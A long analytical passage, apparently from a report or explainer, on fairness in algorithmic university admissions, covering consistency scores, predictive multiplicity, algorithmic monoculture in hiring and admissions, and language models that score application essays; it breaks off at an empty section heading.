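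The program was also unusually easy to test, because it had an explicit penalty for race. GRADE did not use race as an input, so changing an applicant's race would have revealed nothing. An investigator would have had to compare scores and errors across groups, or change proxies such as the applicant's university, which also alters real qualifications. Comparing groups requires data on race. British application forms didn't collect it in the 1980s, and the Commission recommended adding a question about racial origin so that schools could monitor their decisions. A university can withhold the answers from its readers and its model and still use them to check the results.

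## Do models treat similar applicants more alike than people do?

The St George's program discriminated, but it always gave the same score to two applicants with identical details. In *Fairness And Performance In Harmony*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this kind of consistency with real applications to an engineering university. They concluded that models treat similar applicants more alike than people do, and are fairer for that reason. They found a large gap, but much of it could come from how they decided which applicants were similar.

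### The study of 870 applications

The study used 870 applicant profiles from the 2024 admissions cycle. Each contained A-level results, O-level results (from exams pupils sit at about 16), a record of leadership roles and answers to five essay questions. The questions covered the applicant's motivation, challenges, creative achievements, distinctive qualities and fit with the university. The researchers also combined all the material into one document.

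They used BERT, an early language model, to convert the text into vectors, which here are lists of 768 numbers. Similar passages tend to get similar vectors. Each applicant had five vectors, one for each of the four parts and one for the combined document, for a total of 3,840 numbers.

People at the university had made decisions at three stages. Shortlisting determined who got an interview, interviewers then recommended whether to admit each applicant, and a committee made the offers. The researchers coded every decision as 1 for yes and 0 for no.

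They compared these decisions with the predictions of three models. XGBoost combines many small decision trees. Bi-LSTM is a neural network that processes a sequence in both directions. K-nearest neighbours predicts an applicant's result from those of the most similar past applicants. The researchers used 80% of the profiles to train the models, 10% to choose each model's settings and 10% (87 profiles) to test them.

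### Calculating the consistency score

The consistency score compares each applicant's decision with the average decision for the most similar applicants:

C = 1 − (1/N) × Σ |ŷᵢ − mean ŷ of i's k nearest neighbours|

ŷᵢ is the decision on applicant i, N is the number of applicants and k is the number of neighbours. Liu and colleagues set k to 5, which is also the default in AIF360, a software toolkit that tests models for bias. When every decision is 0 or 1, the difference for each applicant is the share of neighbours who got the opposite result. The score is therefore the proportion of applicant–neighbour pairs that got the same decision.

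Suppose six applicants have these results. The example uses two neighbours each, because with five, everyone would be a neighbour of everyone else.

| Applicant | Written application (out of 100) | Interview (out of 10) | People's decision | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 9 | Admit | Admit |
| B | 88 | 8 | Admit | Admit |
| C | 87 | 3 | Reject | Admit |
| D | 71 | 7 | Admit | Reject |
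| E | 70 | 2 | Reject | Reject |
| F | 68 | 1 | Reject | Reject |

If similarity depends on the written application, A, B and C are one another's neighbours, and so are D, E and F. In the people's decisions, A got in and so did one of A's two neighbours, so A's difference is |1 − 0.5| = 0.5. C was rejected although both neighbours got in, so C's difference is 1. The six differences are 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which average 0.67. The people's score is one minus that average, or 0.33, and the model's score is 1.

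If similarity depends on the interview instead, A, B and D are neighbours, and so are C, E and F. The people now score 1 and the model 0.33, although no decision has changed. The people based their decisions on the interview and the model used the written application, so each looks consistent only when similarity is measured on the material it used.

Liu and colleagues reported these scores:

| | Recommendation | Offer |
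|---|---|---|
| People | 0.563 | 0.602 |
| XGBoost | 0.752 | 0.748 |
| Bi-LSTM | 0.807 | 0.780 |

The models' lead ranges from 14.5 points, for XGBoost on offers, to 24.4 points, for Bi-LSTM on recommendations. In their abstract, the researchers give the range as 14.08% to 18.79%, which doesn't match the table. Human consistency rose from recommendations to offers, the later stage, but the researchers write that it declined during the process.

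### What random decisions would score

A model that rejected everyone would score 1 for consistency. In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, Fleisher (2021) uses such a system to argue that treating similar people similarly doesn't guarantee fairness, because applicants who could have succeeded would have good reason to complain.

Even random decisions can score well. If a university admits a share p of its applicants without regard to their files, two applicants get the same result with probability p² + (1 − p)², so the expected score is:

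C = 1 − 2p(1 − p)

A lottery's expected score is 0.5 if the university admits half of its applicants, 0.625 if it admits a quarter and 0.82 if it admits a tenth. A highly selective university could therefore choose students by lottery and score higher than any model in the study.

The human scores are easier to interpret if we know what share of applicants received offers. The study doesn't report this, but we can estimate it from a companion paper. In *BGM-HAN*, Liu, Lee and Lim (2025) tested a new neural network on what they describe as 3,083 profiles, with 5% held back for testing. Their XGBoost and Bi-LSTM accuracy figures match those in the 870-profile study to four decimal places, so the two papers probably share test results. The new network's accuracy, precision and recall all fit a test set of 87 applicants in which 48 had one outcome and 39 had the other. The figures for GPT-4o,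 a language model they also tested, fit a split of 97 to 78, and both splits are about 55% to 45%.

The formula gives the same score whichever group received the offers. Random decisions would score about 0.51, so the human offers scored roughly 10 points above chance. The recommendations scored about 6 points above chance, if interviewers recommended a similar share of applicants.

However, unequal admission rates can't explain the models' higher scores. A model would have to give about 87% of applicants the same decision to reach 0.78 by chance. With outcomes split 55 to 45, such a model could match at most 68% of them, but Bi-LSTM matched 83%.

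### What the vectors leave out

The human scores may be low because people used information that the vectors don't contain. *Towards Objective and Unbiased Decision Assessments with LLM-Enhanced Hierarchical Attention Networks* (Liu, Lim and Lee, 2024), an earlier paper on the same admissions process, explains that faculty and staff based their recommendations on structured interviews. The data used for the models and the similarity measure didn't include those interviews. Two applicants with similar files but very different interviews would therefore count as neighbours, and treating them differently would lower the human score.

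The earlier paper reports a correlation of 0.67 between shortlisting and offers and 0.62 between recommendations and offers, and suggests that cognitive bias may explain why these are well below 1. But correlations below 1 would be expected even without bias, because interviews are meant to affect who gets in, and a committee with limited places can't make an offer to everyone whom interviewers recommend.

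The vectors probably omit some of the written application too. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, roughly 400 English words, and all five essays shared one vector. BERT was also trained to predict missing words, not to judge how strong an applicant is, so it might give similar vectors to a strong and a weak essay about the same sport.

Another sign that the similarity measure works poorly is that the nearest-neighbour model matched only 69% of offers, compared with 79% for XGBoost and 83% for Bi-LSTM. Liu and colleagues conclude that the nearest-neighbour model is too simple to capture the complex patterns in human decisions. But the human consistency score also assumes that applicants with similar vectors should have similar results. If that assumption predicts offers poorly, it is also a poor standard for judging people. The other two models' closer match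 suggests that people were following patterns in the files that the distance between vectors doesn't capture.

The models also had an advantage because their predictions used the same vectors that defined which applicants were similar. Applicants with nearly identical vectors will usually get the same prediction. More generally, a model's predictions tend to be smoother than the scattered decisions it was fitted to, whether the scatter comes from error or from good reasons that the model can't detect.

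Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026), in *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, use the score because it is simple, but warn that it is sensitive to the choice of distance measure and that averaging can hide unfair treatment of individuals. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, propose giving each applicant a separate score, so that a university can see whose result was unusual. They note that adding or removing other applicants can change this score even if the applicant's own result stays the same.

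Unusual applicants are a problem for any version of the consistency measure. The five nearest neighbours of someone with a rare background may not be very similar to that person. Zhao and Ng instead compare applicants only with people within a fixed distance, but then an applicant with no one within that distance counts as perfectly consistent. They recommend reporting how many people the comparison covers.

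### Small numbers and unexplained figures

The test set has only 87 profiles, so one applicant accounts for more than a percentage point of accuracy. The study gives no confidence intervals. If decisions were unrelated to similarity, a consistency score would typically vary by two or three points by chance. The human recommendations are therefore only about two standard errors above the random level, but the models' leads are too large to dismiss as chance.

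But the researchers may not have calculated the human and model scores in the same way. With 87 applicants, five neighbours each and yes-or-no decisions, every possible score is a multiple of 1/435. The human scores are 245/435 and 262/435, but none of the four model scores is a multiple of 1/435. The researchers may have averaged several runs, or used the models' predicted probabilities instead of final decisions.

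Using probabilities could raise the models' scores considerably. Suppose a model gives an applicant a 55% chance and all five neighbours a 45% chance. The difference is only 0.1, but if the university admits everyone above 50%, the applicant gets in and none of the neighbours do, which is a difference of 1. Zhao and Ng also point out that differences between neighbours can cancel out. An applicant with a predicted chance of 50% would count as perfectly consistent with two neighbours at 10% and 90%.

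Liu and colleagues report accuracy of 82.8% for Bi-LSTM and 81.6% for human shortlisting, where accuracy means agreement with the university's own offers. The difference doesn't show that Bi-LSTM chose better students. Bi-LSTM learned to predict those offers, whereas a shortlist is supposed to include people who won't get one, and the measure counts each of them as a mistake.

### Removing gendered words

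In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether removing signs of gender would make the models less accurate. They deleted pronouns, titles and words such as "son" and "daughter" from the essays and leadership records, then asked BERT to guess each applicant's gender. Before the deletions, BERT confidently classified 46.7% of profiles as female and 43.6% as male. Afterwards, it confidently classified 7.7% as female and 10.9% as male. The table gives the total as 870 profiles, but its counts add up to 1,121.

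XGBoost's accuracy stayed at 80.5%, Bi-LSTM's rose from 82.8% to 84.7%, and the nearest-neighbour model's rose from 63.2% to 66.7%. Liu and colleagues conclude that removing bias can improve performance. But the nearest-neighbour model's gain is three more correct predictions out of 87, and Bi-LSTM's 84.7% isn't possible with that many applicants, since 73 correct predictions would give 83.9% and 74 would give 85.1%.

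The experiment also provides little evidence about fairness between men and women. Liu and colleagues define group fairness as equal accuracy for both, but their "discrimination score" is just the change in overall accuracy after the deletions, and they report no separate results for each sex. The academic records still named each applicant's school, which could reveal the sex of anyone from a single-sex school.

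The experiment gives an indication of how stable the consistency scores are. With the original text, XGBoost scored 0.730 and Bi-LSTM 0.757 on offers, each about 0.02 lower than in the main results.

### The case for the models

The best argument for Liu and colleagues' conclusion is that a trained model like XGBoost gives the same file the same result every time, while human decisions partly depend on who reads the file and on the order of interviews. This argument doesn't depend on their score, and it means that some of the scatter in this study was probably noise.

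Bi-LSTM's agreement with 83% of offers also matters here, because a model can be perfectly consistent while ignoring everything a university values. Liu and colleagues recommend a fairly modest use for such models: staff would take a second look at files where the model and the human decision differ sharply. This could be worthwhile even if the people are right most of the time, because it requires only an extra reading. The university's admissions team was already piloting a related system in late 2024, and the researchers expected it to be in use by early 2025.

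The argument supports using models to find possible mistakes, but it doesn't show that the models are fairer. Many of the flagged files might belong to applicants whose interviews revealed something important, and the models may have copied bias from the past offers.

### Consistency and validity

A score's validity is how well it measures what a university wants to know, such as whether an applicant will do well. Noise limits validity. If the noise is random, the correlation between a score and a later result is:

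observed correlation = correlation without noise × √reliability

A model can be more consistent than a human reader and still predict success less well. Suppose readers' scores would have a correlation of 0.8 with later success if they contained no noise, but a single reader has a reliability of 0.5. That reader's scores would then have a correlation of 0.8 × √0.5 = 0.57 with success. A model that always gives the same application the same score has a reliability of 1, but if it relies on less relevant information, its correlation might be only 0.5. Averaging three readers' scores would raise their reliability to 0.75 and their correlation to 0.69, so a university should compare a model with the average of several readers as well as with one.

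Two judges can also disagree even if each always repeats its own decisions. In *Beyond fabrication* (2026), two AI judges graded 30 submissions by AI research agents. When each judge graded the same submission again, at least 93% of its detailed findings stayed the same. Yet on one test, one judge passed 12 submissions and the other passed 6. Either at least one judge was consistently wrong about several submissions, or the two applied different standards.

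Models, like strict rubrics, can also suppress legitimate disagreement. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three trained examiners and 26 language models grade the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. The examiners and models agreed where the marking rules were explicit. When the rules didn't cover an issue, the examiners split two to one between coherent interpretations, while 22 of the models gave scores in or near the majority's range. A university that chose a model because it agreed with most human readers there could lose the minority view without deciding to reject it.

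### A fairer comparison

A better test would give people and models the same material, with interviews recorded for both or withheld from both. A university could take 300 past applications and hide 100 duplicates among them. Readers would score the two copies several weeks apart, as in a test for occasion noise. The second copy would have a new name and layout to make it harder to recognise.

A model that always gives the same file the same score will pass any consistency test that uses only duplicates, so the test should also include files with small alterations. Rewording a sentence or reordering a list of activities shouldn't change the result, but lowering two grades or removing a major achievement should usually lower the score. The second kind of change is needed because a model that rejected everyone would pass a test that used only the first.

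People and models should fill the same number of places, because admission rates affect how often decisions match by chance. If readers changed their decisions on 20 of 100 duplicated files, the standard error would be about 4 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish them from a model that changed 5.

Researchers would then measure validity on the same files. They could use later grades and graduation for students who enrolled, and the average score from a separate panel of readers for the other applicants. The panel's readers could share a bias, so their average could not settle whether groups were treated fairly.

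No published study appears to have done all of this with university applications, but several have done parts of it in other settings. *APRES* (2026) compares committees of language models with human committees at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference that twice had separate committees review the same papers. The human committees disagreed on 25.9% of papers in 2014 and 23% in 2021. The language models usually disagreed less, especially when they belonged to the same family. But running one model twice is more like asking the same committee twice than asking two separate ones. Models from different families are a closer comparison, and some of those pairs disagreed more than a random baseline.

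*Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (2026) made 42 small changes across six grant proposals and collected 7,347 observations from three AI review systems. How often the systems detected a change depended heavily on its type, and they did not flag random abbreviations. When two of the systems scored the same proposal repeatedly, their intraclass correlation coefficients were only 0.14 and 0.11, so most of the variation in scores was noise. Because the study used only six proposals, these figures could be quite different for another set.

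Duplicates sometimes arise naturally. *Reducing research bureaucracy in UK higher education* (2025) used AI to rate research papers, some of which two universities had submitted independently. Although each rating was an average of five attempts, two of the duplicated papers received ratings on different sides of the boundary between two and three stars. Admissions offices could run a similar check on applicants who send the same essays to two of their programmes.

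Research on student work shows how much the task matters. In *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025), five language models each scored 67 Italian psychology essays three times. The models agreed only weakly with their own earlier scores, with a median below 0.30, where 1 means identical rankings. Their agreement with human graders was not statistically significant. Newer models have since replaced those five.

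People can be highly consistent when an answer is clearly right or wrong. *Use of Large Language Models for Automated Short-Answer Question Grading* analysed 902 answers to medical exam questions. Human graders had agreement of 0.90 to 0.92 with each other and 0.85 to 0.98 with their own earlier grades, on a version of kappa that gives more weight to larger disagreements. *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts* (Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues, 2026) also measured both repeatability and agreement with experts, using medical students' summaries of clinical cases. Application essays have no single correct answer, so neither people nor models are likely to grade them as consistently as factual exam questions.

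*Using Large Language Models to Support High Volume Application Review* (2026) describes an American-style admissions task that has already moved from people to a language model. A programme that places undergraduates in research used to recruit and train a team of graders. Now a language model scores every applicant for passion, clarity of purpose and resilience, and a coordinator uses the scores to draw up a shortlist. The developers found that the model's reliability varied between versions and with the quality of the application, but they did not formally compare it with the reliability of the human graders.

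## Can equally accurate models give the same applicant different answers?

A university could usually have trained other models that were just as accurate as the one it uses, and some of them would have scored the same applicant's file differently. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. The university normally doesn't see it, because it uses only the model it kept, which gives the same file the same score every time.

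### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose a university tests two models on ten past applicants, five of whom it admitted.

| Applicants | University's decision | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Admit | Admit | Admit |
| D | Admit | Admit | Reject |
| E | Admit | Reject | Admit |
| F | Reject | Admit | Reject |
| G | Reject | Reject | Admit |
| H, I, J | Reject | Reject | Reject |

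Each model matches eight of the ten decisions and admits five people, but the models disagree about applicants D, E, F and G. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) explains that this happens because there are many ways to distribute the same number of errors across a population.

These differences come from developers' ordinary decisions about which years of applications to train on, which inputs to include, how to fill in missing data and where to set the cut-off. Many training methods also use random numbers, so a different random seed (the number that starts the sequence) gives a different model. Lee and colleagues built two similarly accurate models for a selective university, changing only the training years, and the models put 73.2% of applicants in different deciles. A language model may also answer the same question differently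 when asked twice.

The choice between equally accurate models mostly affects borderline applicants. Suppose the cut-off is 0.80 and each applicant's score varies across retrained models with a standard deviation of 0.05. An applicant whose scores average 0.95 would clear the cut-off with 99.9% of the models, but one who averages 0.82 would clear it with only 66%. At a very selective university, even borderline applicants have outscored most of the pool.

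Unusual applicants are also at risk of getting different answers, because a model has few similar cases to learn from. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) note in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* that adding one other person to the training data, or removing one, can radically change the predictions for some people.

### Ambiguity, discrepancy and self-consistency

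Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) proposed two measures in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*. Both compare a baseline model, the one the university plans to use, with every model whose error rate exceeds the baseline's by at most a small margin, ε.

ambiguity = share of people whose result at least one competing model would change

discrepancy = largest share of people whose results would change if the university switched to a single competing model

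A third model might also be right about eight applicants but get C and H wrong. With model 1 as the baseline, switching to model 2 would change the results for D, E, F and G, while switching to model 3 would change them for C, E, F and H. Either switch affects four people, so discrepancy is 40%. Ambiguity is 60%, because six people (C to H) would get a different result from model 2, model 3 or both.

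Marx and colleagues compared models on the COMPAS data about American defendants, allowing competing models to be up to 1% less accurate than the best one. Switching from the best model to a single competing model could change the predictions for over 17% of defendants (discrepancy), and 44% received a different prediction from at least one competing model (ambiguity).

They also proved a limit:

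discrepancy ≤ 2 × error rate + ε

Two models can give opposite answers about a person only if one of them is wrong, so their disagreements can't outnumber their combined errors. GRADE, the model that screened doctoral applicants in Texas, matched 87.1% of the committee's decisions. Another equally accurate model could therefore have disagreed with it on at most 25.8% of applicants.

These are worst-case figures. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) finds that the problem may be far less severe in practice because even a large set of competing models can make mostly the same predictions.

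Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measure how often models typically agree. They train B models on random resamples of the same data and count how many admit a given applicant (B₁) and how many reject the applicant (B₀). Self-consistency is the chance that two of these models, picked at random, agree:

self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

If 90 of 100 models admit an applicant and 10 reject them, self-consistency is 1 − (2 × 10 × 90)/(100 × 99) = 0.82. It is 1 if all the models agree and about 0.5 if they split evenly.

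Across 101 models of a common type, about half of the people in the COMPAS data had a self-consistency below 0.7. For nearly a quarter, it was close to 0.5, so their results depended almost entirely on which model a court used. Average error rates differed little between racial groups, so a check on group fairness alone would have missed the problem.

A university can calculate self-consistency for rejected applicants too, since the formula doesn't require knowing the right answer. For the same reason, all the models could agree about an applicant and still be wrong.

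### Does an arbitrary model wrong the applicant?

Model 1 rejects applicant E, and model 2 would have admitted E. If E asks why, the university can't honestly answer that E was weaker, because it had no better reason to trust model 1 than model 2. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) similarly argues that, in medicine, choosing a model arbitrarily undermines the justification for its predictions. Marx and colleagues think the people affected should have a say in which model an institution selects and be able to contest its predictions.

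Jain and colleagues base their objection on the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness. For Broome, a person has a claim to something if fairness requires that they receive it, for example because of need or merit. When there isn't enough for everyone with an equal claim, each should get an equal chance. Broome adds that someone with a slightly weaker claim should still have some chance, so he favours a lottery weighted by the strength of each claim.

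One reply is that any selection is arbitrary at some point, since every cut-off separates some applicants who are almost the same. Without a model, E's result might have depended on which reader opened the file. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, also question Broome's weighted lottery. They point out that Broome gives no argument for it beyond finding the alternative implausible, and suggest that when claims are unequal, fairness may require giving the places to the people with the strongest claims.

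A hidden, arbitrary choice between equally accurate models differs from an open lottery. If a university announces a draw, rejected applicants know they lost by chance and needn't conclude that they were less able. Nobody can rig a properly run draw, whereas a developer with several equally accurate models could pick the one that favoured the children of donors, and nobody could detect this from the accuracy figures. A draw also gives someone who reapplies a fresh chance, while a model that stays in use may reject the same person every year because of the same quirk.

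This counter-reply is convincing for applicants whose ranking changes from one good model to another, but weak for an applicant whom nearly every model would reject.

### What the remedies cost

The remedy that takes the least computing is to train many models and average their answers or take a majority vote. Cooper and colleagues trained several million models in roughly ten hours of computing, so this is practical for models of this kind. Combining models makes the result depend less on one training sample or random seed. It doesn't help much when the models split 51 to 49, and it can't remove the effect of choices they all share, such as the label. It may also make a decision harder to explain to the applicant.

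A university can instead have the model abstain when its retrained versions disagree, and pass those files to people. Cooper and colleagues tested this on census data, predicting who had a high income. They required a self-consistency of at least 0.75, which means that at least 86 of 100 models must agree. Single models made wrong predictions for 17% of people. With abstention, the error rate fell to 8% among the people who still received a prediction. The withheld predictions would have been wrong close to 40% of the time.

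Abstaining takes staff time. On the COMPAS data, almost half of the cases would have failed the 0.75 test. A stricter university could abstain whenever any competing model disagreed, but *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) points out that its abstention rate would then equal the ambiguity. At the engineering-focused university that Lee and colleagues studied, 42% of applicants had unstable results after race was removed, which would have left staff about 6,500 files to review. Combining models before abstaining leaves fewer cases for staff, but in the census data it raised the error rate on the remaining predictions from 8% to 14%.

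Abstention can also affect groups unequally. In the census data, it was more common for men than for women. Passing an abstained file to a single reader may only replace one arbitrary result with another, so each of these files needs at least two independent readings.

Lotteries cost little to run, but they sometimes select the weaker applicant. Jain and colleagues describe a draw in which each person's chance is their claim divided by the total of all claims. If three applicants for one place have claims of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, their chances are 45%, 40% and 15%. The expected claim of the winner is 0.77, compared with 0.9 if the university picks the top applicant. Limiting the draw to the first two raises the expected claim to 0.85, although the third applicant then has no chance, which Broome would consider unfair. The real loss may be smaller still if equally accurate models disagree about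 which of the two is stronger. Some medical schools have used lotteries to admit students.

The last remedy uses multiplicity to reduce disparities between groups. Suppose E and G come from low-income families and D and F do not. Switching from model 1 to model 2 would admit two more low-income applicants with no loss of accuracy. Black and colleagues argue that developers already compare many candidate models for accuracy, so comparing their effects on different groups would add little work. An independent monitor made this comparison for Upstart, an American lender, and found models with comparable performance and less disparity.

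Such a search has limits. A very accurate model leaves few errors to redistribute, and a developer can't know beforehand which changes will help. The university still ends up with a single model, so D loses a place that D would have had under another model, but the university can at least tell D why it chose that one. Black and colleagues base their argument on American laws on employment, housing and credit, not admissions.

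### When many universities use the same model

If many universities adopt the same model, each may become more consistent, but the same applicants may be rejected by all of them. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farms that plant a single crop and risk losing all of it to one disease.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) show that a shared algorithm can also make selection worse overall, even if it is more accurate than the methods it replaces. In their model, two firms each hire one person, choosing in random order. Each firm uses either its own ranking or a shared algorithm.

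An invented admissions example shows how this works. Two universities have one place each, and one of the three applicants is outstanding. Each university's readers rank that applicant first 80% of the time and last 20% of the time, independently of the other university's readers. A shared model ranks the applicant first 90% of the time and last 10% of the time. These are a university's chances of enrolling the outstanding applicant:

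| | Other university uses its readers | Other university uses the model |
|---|---|---|
| Uses its own readers | 48% | 44% |
| Uses the model | 54% | 45% |

Each university does better with the model, whatever the other does. But if both adopt it, each has a 45% chance, compared with 48% if both keep their readers. The outstanding applicant also does worse, because two independent teams of readers both miss that person only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), while the shared model misses them at both universities 10% of the time.

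Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen at any level of human accuracy under two conditions. When two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. The firm that chooses second must also do better when its competitor's ranking is less accurate. They prove that some more accurate algorithm will produce the paradox, not that every one will. In the example, a model that was right 97% of the time would be better for everyone.

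*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) extends the analysis to many colleges and applicants. If the number of places is fixed, a shared model changes which applicants get no place, but not how many. When many colleges judge independently, almost all the places go to the strongest applicants, because a strong applicant whom one college underrates will usually impress another. With a shared model, some strong applicants are rejected everywhere, but everyone who gets an offer can go to their first choice.

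A shared model also reduces the advantage of sending many applications, since each one gets the same assessment. This matters for equity because, in 2021–22, Common App users who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private high school.

Hedden and Raghavan conclude that critics have exaggerated the danger. They suggest that universities or firms could combine their separate models into one shared model that would perform at least as well and often better, though they doubt whether this is practical. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the greatest possible loss in one kind of hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there.

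### Evidence from hiring

The best data on rejection across many institutions come from employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.2 million applications that pymetrics screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the employer's current staff from other people who had played the games. The models recommended 58.2% of applicants for the average position, and employers usually rejected the rest without further consideration.

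Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied for ten. If each position had turned down 41.8% of its applicants independently, the figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. In a more careful comparison using each position's actual rejection rate, Bommasani and colleagues still found more systemic rejection than expected by chance for every number of applications.

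They also tested 939 applicants against 495 of the company's models. Every applicant would have got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But applicants who applied only to plausible positions would have needed 25 applications to reduce their risk of being rejected everywhere to below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

Bommasani and colleagues contrast these results with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American companies. The fictional applicants were rejected by every company they applied to about as often as they would be if the companies decided independently. But the comparison is limited because the researchers designed these applicants to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so even employers with separate methods will often reject the same weak candidates. Bommasani and colleagues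 acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality, so they can't say how much of the excess in complete rejections came from the shared supplier.

When the researchers pooled all the positions, every racial group passed a common American test for discrimination, which requires each group's recommendation rate to be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. When they examined positions separately, 10.6% of the positions failed the test for Black applicants. A company that sold one admissions tool to 50 universities could likewise report fair results overall even if the tool disadvantaged a group at several of them.

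Systemic rejection could spread to admissions only if many universities competing for the same applicants used the same model, or models with similar training data and labels. Colleges already share some inputs, because Common App sends much the same material to every college, just as pymetrics reused each person's game results for 330 days. But a model that a university trains on its own past decisions will partly reflect that university's preferences. Few American colleges also report using AI to sort or score applications.

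A low score would also have to end an application, or at least keep staff from reading it properly. Where staff still read every file, an applicant can get a second opinion, unless the readers simply follow the score. The harm would be greatest where nearly every option is selective, as in medicine. Most American colleges accept most applicants, so an applicant rejected by a shared model at ten selective universities could still go to college, though perhaps not one that suited them as well.

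Colleges already reject many of the same people because they see the same grades. To find out whether a shared model made this worse, researchers would need to link applicants' admissions decisions across colleges before and after the colleges adopted it, and compare applicants with similar records.

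## What happens when language models score essays and judge applicants?

Some universities now use language models to score application essays, and researchers have had such models decide whether to admit or reject applicants based on their full applications. A model that closely matches human readers' scores can also reward whatever those readers consistently reward, including signs of a financially comfortable background. Many applicants also use language models to write their essays, which makes the essays weaker evidence about them.

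### Training a scorer on human ratings

Developers can adjust a general language model to predict the scores that people gave to a sample of essays, a process called fine-tuning. In *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions*, Lira, Gardner and colleagues (2023) explain each step, using Common App applications from 2008–09. Each application included an essay of up to 150 words about an activity or job.

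Five trained research assistants and 36 admissions officers, who had only brief training, read 3,131 of these essays and recorded whether each one showed any of seven qualities, such as leadership, perseverance and prosocial purpose (wanting to help others). The researchers then adapted RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, to the way applicants write by training it to predict missing words in other applicants' essays. They fine-tuned a separate copy for each quality and each kind of rater. Each copy gave the probability that a rater of that kind would find the quality in an essay.

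Training a model on human ratings can average out raters' random disagreements, but it keeps the preferences they share. Suppose admissions officers notice leadership mainly when an essay mentions a title. A model trained on their ratings will give a team captain a high score and may give a low one to an applicant who ran a household while a parent worked nights. Lira and colleagues found that words such as "president", "leader" and "captain" raised the leadership score. Their model also gave an extremely high score for prosocial purpose to a sentence about donating heroin to a children's shelter.

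Lira and colleagues scored each quality separately so that others could check the scores. They point out that Columbia University began requiring essays a century ago to judge "good character", and that overall judgements like this, made without explanation, let colleges turn away qualified Jewish applicants.

The scores only weakly predicted whether applicants graduated within six years. The researchers applied the models to another 306,463 essays and measured the predictions by AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen graduate outscores a randomly chosen non-graduate, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The seven scores together reached 0.56 with the models trained on assistants' ratings and 0.58 with those trained on officers' ratings. Adding test scores, activities and family background raised the figure to 0.69. On the essays that officers had rated, their own ratings did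 no better than the model's scores, reaching 0.59 against 0.60, a difference that could easily be chance.

General language models have since reduced the number of human ratings a scorer needs. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) gave a language model written rules for grading seven aspects of an essay, including grammar, clarity and demonstrated leadership. An essay with no more than one surface error, for example, got 5 out of 5 for grammar. Five admissions officers rated up to 100 essays each, and the researchers used these ratings to set the weight of each aspect. The combined score had a correlation of 0.70 with the officers' average ratings. The officers' preferences still affect this kind of scorer, but anyone can read the rules and the seven weights.

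### What an essay reveals about family income

Essays contain a lot of information about an applicant's background, whether or not a scorer uses it. In *Essay content and style are strongly related to household income*, Alvero, Giebel and colleagues (2021) analysed 238,892 essays by 59,723 people who applied to the University of California in November 2016. They measured content by using software to group words that often appear together into 70 topics, and measured style by counting 89 features, such as commas, pronouns and long words.

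Essay topics explained 16% of the variation in applicants' reported household income, style explained 13%, and SAT scores explained 12%. The corresponding correlations are about 0.40, 0.36 and 0.34, so essays were only somewhat more closely related to income than SAT scores were. Essays about human nature or the search for answers tended to come from richer applicants with higher test scores, while essays about tutoring groups or time management tended to come from poorer applicants with lower scores. An earlier version of the study, *Essay Content is Strongly Related to Household Income and SAT Scores* (2021), reports that topics explained 49% of the variation in SAT scores and style explained 44%.

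The University of California stopped considering SAT scores in 2021. The study by Alvero and colleagues suggests that a university can't remove the influence of family income just by dropping a test and relying more on essays. The study shows what a scorer could pick up from the essays, but it didn't examine how readers scored them or who got in, so it doesn't show what any particular scorer rewards.

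Lira and colleagues' scores, by contrast, varied little with applicants' backgrounds. Demographic groups differed by an average of 0.05 to 0.06 standard deviations on the personal qualities, compared with 0.38 on standardised tests. However, women scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than men on prosocial purpose, in line with the human ratings. The models' agreement with human raters was similar across groups. Agreement differed detectably in about a tenth of comparisons, and roughly half of those differences favoured the disadvantaged group.

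Lira and colleagues suggest that personal qualities are spread more evenly across social groups than topics and vocabulary are. The essays in their study were also much shorter, and all answered one question about an activity. The human ratings differed little between groups, so the models had little group difference to learn from them. A model trained on readers' overall impressions of long personal statements might reproduce larger differences.

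Essays written by AI also resemble those of privileged applicants. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy* (2025) used models trained on real essays to classify AI-written ones by applicant background. About half of the real applicants had parents who had attended college, but these models put 74% to 90% of the AI-written essays in that category. They attributed 60% to 95% to private school pupils, although 85% of the real applicants had attended public high schools. However, essays from three of the language models more closely resembled those of applicants with below-median grades.

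### Why a model can agree with readers more than they agree with each other

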